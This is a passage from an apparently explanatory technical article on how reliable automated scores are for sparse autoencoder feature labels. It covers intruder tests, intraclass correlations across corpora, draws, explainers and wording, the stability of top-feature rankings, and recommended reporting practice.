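Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two researchers' results correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.69 with the other's. These figures are promising, but the smaller comparison used only three to five trials per feature, and people who hadn't designed the test might agree less. The choice of model also matters, since the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time and its results correlated at 0.52 with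 the human ones.

A researcher could combine the test with an ordinary label score like this:

| | High label score | Low label score |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder easy to find | The label probably captures the pattern | The feature has a pattern, but the label misses it or the scorer misreads it |
| Intruder hard to find | The label test may contain a clue of the kind Chen found | There may be no short label that fits |

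In Paulo and Belrose's data, the correlation with human accuracy on the intruder test was 0.77 for fuzzing scores and 0.48 for detection scores. Squaring 0.77 gives 0.59, so fuzzing scores share more than half of their variation with a test that involves no label. A high fuzzing score may reflect an easy feature as much as a good label. Any comparison of two explainers' average scores should therefore use the same features for both.

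The intruder test doesn't use a label, so it can't show that a label is too broad. Features that respond to a single word also pass easily, so many features of random models would probably pass. The intruder's marks could also help identify it, since random marks tend to be scattered while active tokens are often next to each other. Testing an explanation-free rule could show how much that helps.

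In a variation on the test, all five excerpts activate the feature, but the intruder activates it at a different strength from the other four. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the intruder could be found only by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when the intruder came from the weakest tenth of activations and the others from the strongest. For many features, a label that fits the strongest activations may need to change, not just become broader, to fit the weakest.

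## Whether scores repeat when the procedure changes

A score can depend on the label, as Chen's controls require, and still change when someone reruns the test. Researchers have to choose the texts, the model that writes the label and the label's wording. If the score depends heavily on such choices, a gap between two published scores is weak evidence that the labels or the SAEs differ.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which checks whether a feature's strongest activations belong to texts that fit the label. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 features from each, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

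- Corpus: the texts came from the Pile (a mixed collection of mainly web text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code.
- Draw: they made five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly. The explainer wrote a new label for each selection.
- Explainer: either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label.
- Wording: they scored the original label and three paraphrases on the same texts.

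Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how well repeated scores agree:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from run to run. The ICC is 1 if each feature's score is the same in every run, and near 0 if scores from one run don't help predict scores from the next. Van der Ben's group rates an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.5 as poor.

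Here are three invented runs for three features.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight ends | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Currency symbols | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plural nouns | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

To estimate the ICC from k runs, let B be k times the variance of the features' average scores, and let W be the average of the variances within each feature. Then

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W).

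For runs 1 and 2, the features' averages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Their variance is 0.04, so B is 0.08. The variances within the features are 0.02, 0 and 0.02, so W is 0.013 and the ICC is 0.71.

Run 3 is run 2 with 0.4 subtracted from every score. The features stay in the same order, but the ICC for runs 1 and 3 is −0.08. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain that the true value can't be negative, so a negative result is a poor estimate. They also warn that this version of the ICC is misleading when a whole run shifts up or down. The consistency ICC ignores such shifts and is 0.60 for both pairs of runs.

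### Which changes matter

The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

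Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on how a label is worded, and detection also remains reliable when a different model writes the label. But all four scores are unreliable when the texts change. Even detection, the most reliable score overall, has ICCs of only 0.18 and 0.07 across draws of texts.

The tests were small. Detection used at most ten active and ten inactive texts per feature, and nearly half of the features had fewer than ten active texts in a given corpus. The paper defines simulation as predicting an activation for every token, but the printed prompt calls for one number per text. If the software matches the prompt, a test with 20 texts gives a correlation between two lists of only 20 numbers. If the true correlation were zero, chance alone would typically move the measured one about 0.23 away from zero.

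### Shifts that affect every feature

The average scores on the five draws reveal a further problem.

| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
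| Detection, Pythia | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If the draws were independent for each feature, chance would change an average over 150 or more features by only a few hundredths of a point. But the simulation averages vary by more than half a point, and the two models show almost the same pattern, so something in each draw must have affected all features alike. One possibility is a shared random seed that picked texts of the same rank for every feature or put them in the same order. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern and describes average scores as stable across most conditions.

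For draws, van der Ben and colleagues used the version of the ICC that Liljequist and colleagues warn against. A rough estimate of the consistency ICC, based on the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus on simulation, and about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.01 for Apertus on purity. Neither score is reliable, even after allowing for the shifts.

### The top ten features

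Researchers often use scores to choose a few features to study or amplify, so it matters whether the same features score highest each time. Van der Ben and colleagues measure this with the IoU, or Jaccard overlap, between the sets of the k highest-scoring features in two runs.

Two random sets of k features out of N overlap by about k/(2N − k). Dividing the observed overlap by this figure gives the lift, which is 1 for sets that agree no better than chance. With 250 features, the chance overlap of two top-ten lists is 0.02. If the lists share four features, their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25, and the lift is about 12.

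When only the wording changed, detection had a lift of 43 for Pythia and 44 for Apertus, so about nine of the top ten stayed the same. Across draws, the lift was 2.1 and 1.0 for detection, and 0.8 and 1.0 for simulation. The top ten on one draw were therefore little or no help in predicting the top ten on another.

The average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on all five draws because individual features' gains and losses cancelled out. A steady average is therefore not evidence that the ranking is steady. Ties may account for some of the changes in ranking. With ten active and ten inactive texts and yes-or-no answers, the detection score changes in steps of 0.05, so many features will have the same score.

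### Corpus differences can be real

A feature may respond to different things in different kinds of text, so a low ICC across corpora does not necessarily mean the score is faulty. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this for neurons in BERT, an early language model. On questions from the website Quora, one neuron was most active on those about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on historical events with dates, and in novels, on people taking objects out of pockets and bags. The researchers examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora.

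An SAE feature's label can change with the corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a Pythia feature whose label was about infections on three corpora and about computer viruses on code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. Another feature's label changed from descriptions of products on the Pile to "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, and its score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. Each label could be right for its own corpus.

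The researchers argue that this can't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, since both are general web text. They cite a lift of 0.68 for the top ten in simulation, but that is also their Pythia average across all pairs of corpora, so it may not describe this pair. Changing the corpus also changes the texts, which affects scores even within one corpus. Taking two samples from each corpus would show how much of the disagreement comes from the corpus itself.

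### Matching labels, different scores

Checking whether an explainer writes similar labels each time can't replace repeating the scores, although it would be easier. One Pythia feature had nearly the same label on all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, with an average cosine of 0.96 between the label embeddings. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Similar labels can get different scores because a score also depends on the texts in the test.

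Labels can also have a high cosine similarity when their meanings differ. Depending on the corpus, one Apertus feature had labels about titles and headings, ends of phrases, the passive voice or assembly language, yet the average cosine between these labels was 0.81. The paper reports no baseline from random pairs of labels, so its average of 0.89 across draws for Pythia is hard to interpret.

### Is fuzzing sensitive to wording?

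Fuzzing has a low ICC across paraphrases. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude from this that it responds to surface wording rather than meaning, but two other explanations are possible.

The scorer may answer differently when it sees the same label again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models rate the same answers 50 times, and the models' ICCs were 0.58 and 0.77. Van der Ben's group doesn't report a second run with identical wording, so randomness in the scorer would look like sensitivity to wording. Simulation and detection had high ICCs, which this randomness would have lowered, so it must be small for those two methods.

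Fuzzing also scored barely above chance in this study, averaging between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, where guessing scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76 with Llama 70B. If all features score close to chance, scores vary little between features, and the ICC will be low even if the scorer treats every paraphrase alike.

The high ICCs for the other scores could be slightly inflated, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o mini wrote them for Pythia, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, but the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

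### Procedure and SAE design

The researchers also compared three SAE designs. One uses a penalty to keep most features inactive, another keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs, and the third does the same but arranges its features in nested groups. The researchers then estimated what share of the variance in scores came from each source, and the table gives these percentages for Pythia and Apertus.

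| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The procedure accounts for at least 85% of the variance in every row, but the comparison tends to understate the effect of SAE design. The researchers could follow the same feature from one draw to the next. Different SAEs have different features, so the researchers could compare SAEs only by their average scores. Averages over hundreds of features vary much less than the scores of single features. For Pythia, the three designs' average simulation scores were 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76, a variance of 0.006. The variance of a single feature's score across draws, calculated from the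 published figures, was about 0.12, or 20 times as large. The table's shares of 2% and 50% have a similar ratio.

The results are therefore evidence mainly against comparing averages from different papers. The largest gap between SAE designs was 0.17, for simulation on Apertus, while changing the draw moved the same model's average by as much as 0.59. The results don't show that SAE design is unimportant, or that researchers can't compare two SAEs using the same procedure.

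The study covers only one layer of each model and one scorer, so other setups may be more or less stable.

### A steady score can still be wrong

The ICC measures reliability, not validity. Detection was the steadiest score overall, but in this study it is an AUC that compares active texts with random inactive ones, which hardly penalizes broad labels. The label "Sport" would repeatedly score about 0.95 for the tight end feature. One Apertus feature was labeled "Specific names, places, or technical terms" on one draw and given a narrower label, about names followed by a brief description, on another. Detection gave the broad label 0.65 and the narrower one 0.50, while simulation gave them −0.47 and 0.53. These scores are so unreliable that the example is only an illustration, but repeating the detection test would not show whether the broad label was too broad.

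Low reliability limits validity. If the errors in two measures are independent, a score with reliability r can't correlate above √r with any other measure. Detection on Pythia had an ICC of 0.18 across draws, so its limit is 0.42. Paulo and colleagues' detection and fuzzing scores had correlations of 0.59 and 0.69 with human ratings, so their reliability was probably at least 0.35 and 0.48. They tested each label on 200 texts. The low ICCs in van der Ben and colleagues' study may therefore be due more to small tests than to detection or fuzzing in general.

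### What to report and how often to repeat

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers report the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject matter |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a warning if there was only one |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the lift for the top features, or both |

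The list should also include the scorer, its prompt and the choice of inactive texts, all of which can change a score. The researchers suggest a minimum ICC of 0.5 and a minimum lift of 2, but none of their four scores reaches that ICC across draws.

Averaging over several draws makes a score more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Generalized reliability based on distances* explains, gives the reliability of an average over m draws as

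R = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the reliability of one draw. Solving for m gives the number of draws needed to reach a target R:

m = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)).

| Score and model | ICC for one draw | Draws for 0.5 | Draws for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Pythia | 0.18 | 5 | 14 |
| Detection, Apertus | 0.07 | 14 | 40 |
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 0.35 | 2 | 6 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 0.16 | 6 | 16 |

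These numbers are rough. For detection on Apertus, the confidence interval for the number of draws needed to reach a reliability of 0.75 runs from 20 to 212. For simulation and purity, the ICCs are too close to zero to estimate the number of draws needed. *Temporal Consistency and Averaging Sensitivity of Released Smart-Insole Gait Summaries*, a study of sensors in shoes, likewise gives no number in such cases. Making more than ten draws of ten texts without repeats would also require a pool of more than 100 texts.

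The estimates apply to ranking features when each draw gets a new label. This study didn't score one fixed label across draws, which would mean keeping the label and changing only the test texts. If the label keeps changing, researchers could report several candidates. Yan and colleagues do this for image models by resampling the test pictures, choosing a label each time, and building a set of labels with a guaranteed probability of including the right one.

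When we compare two SAEs' average scores, errors in single features mostly cancel out, but shifts that affect every feature don't. Using the same draws for both SAEs would remove any shift that affects them equally. The published data don't show whether the shifts affect both SAEs equally, so we can't work out from these data how many draws the comparison needs.
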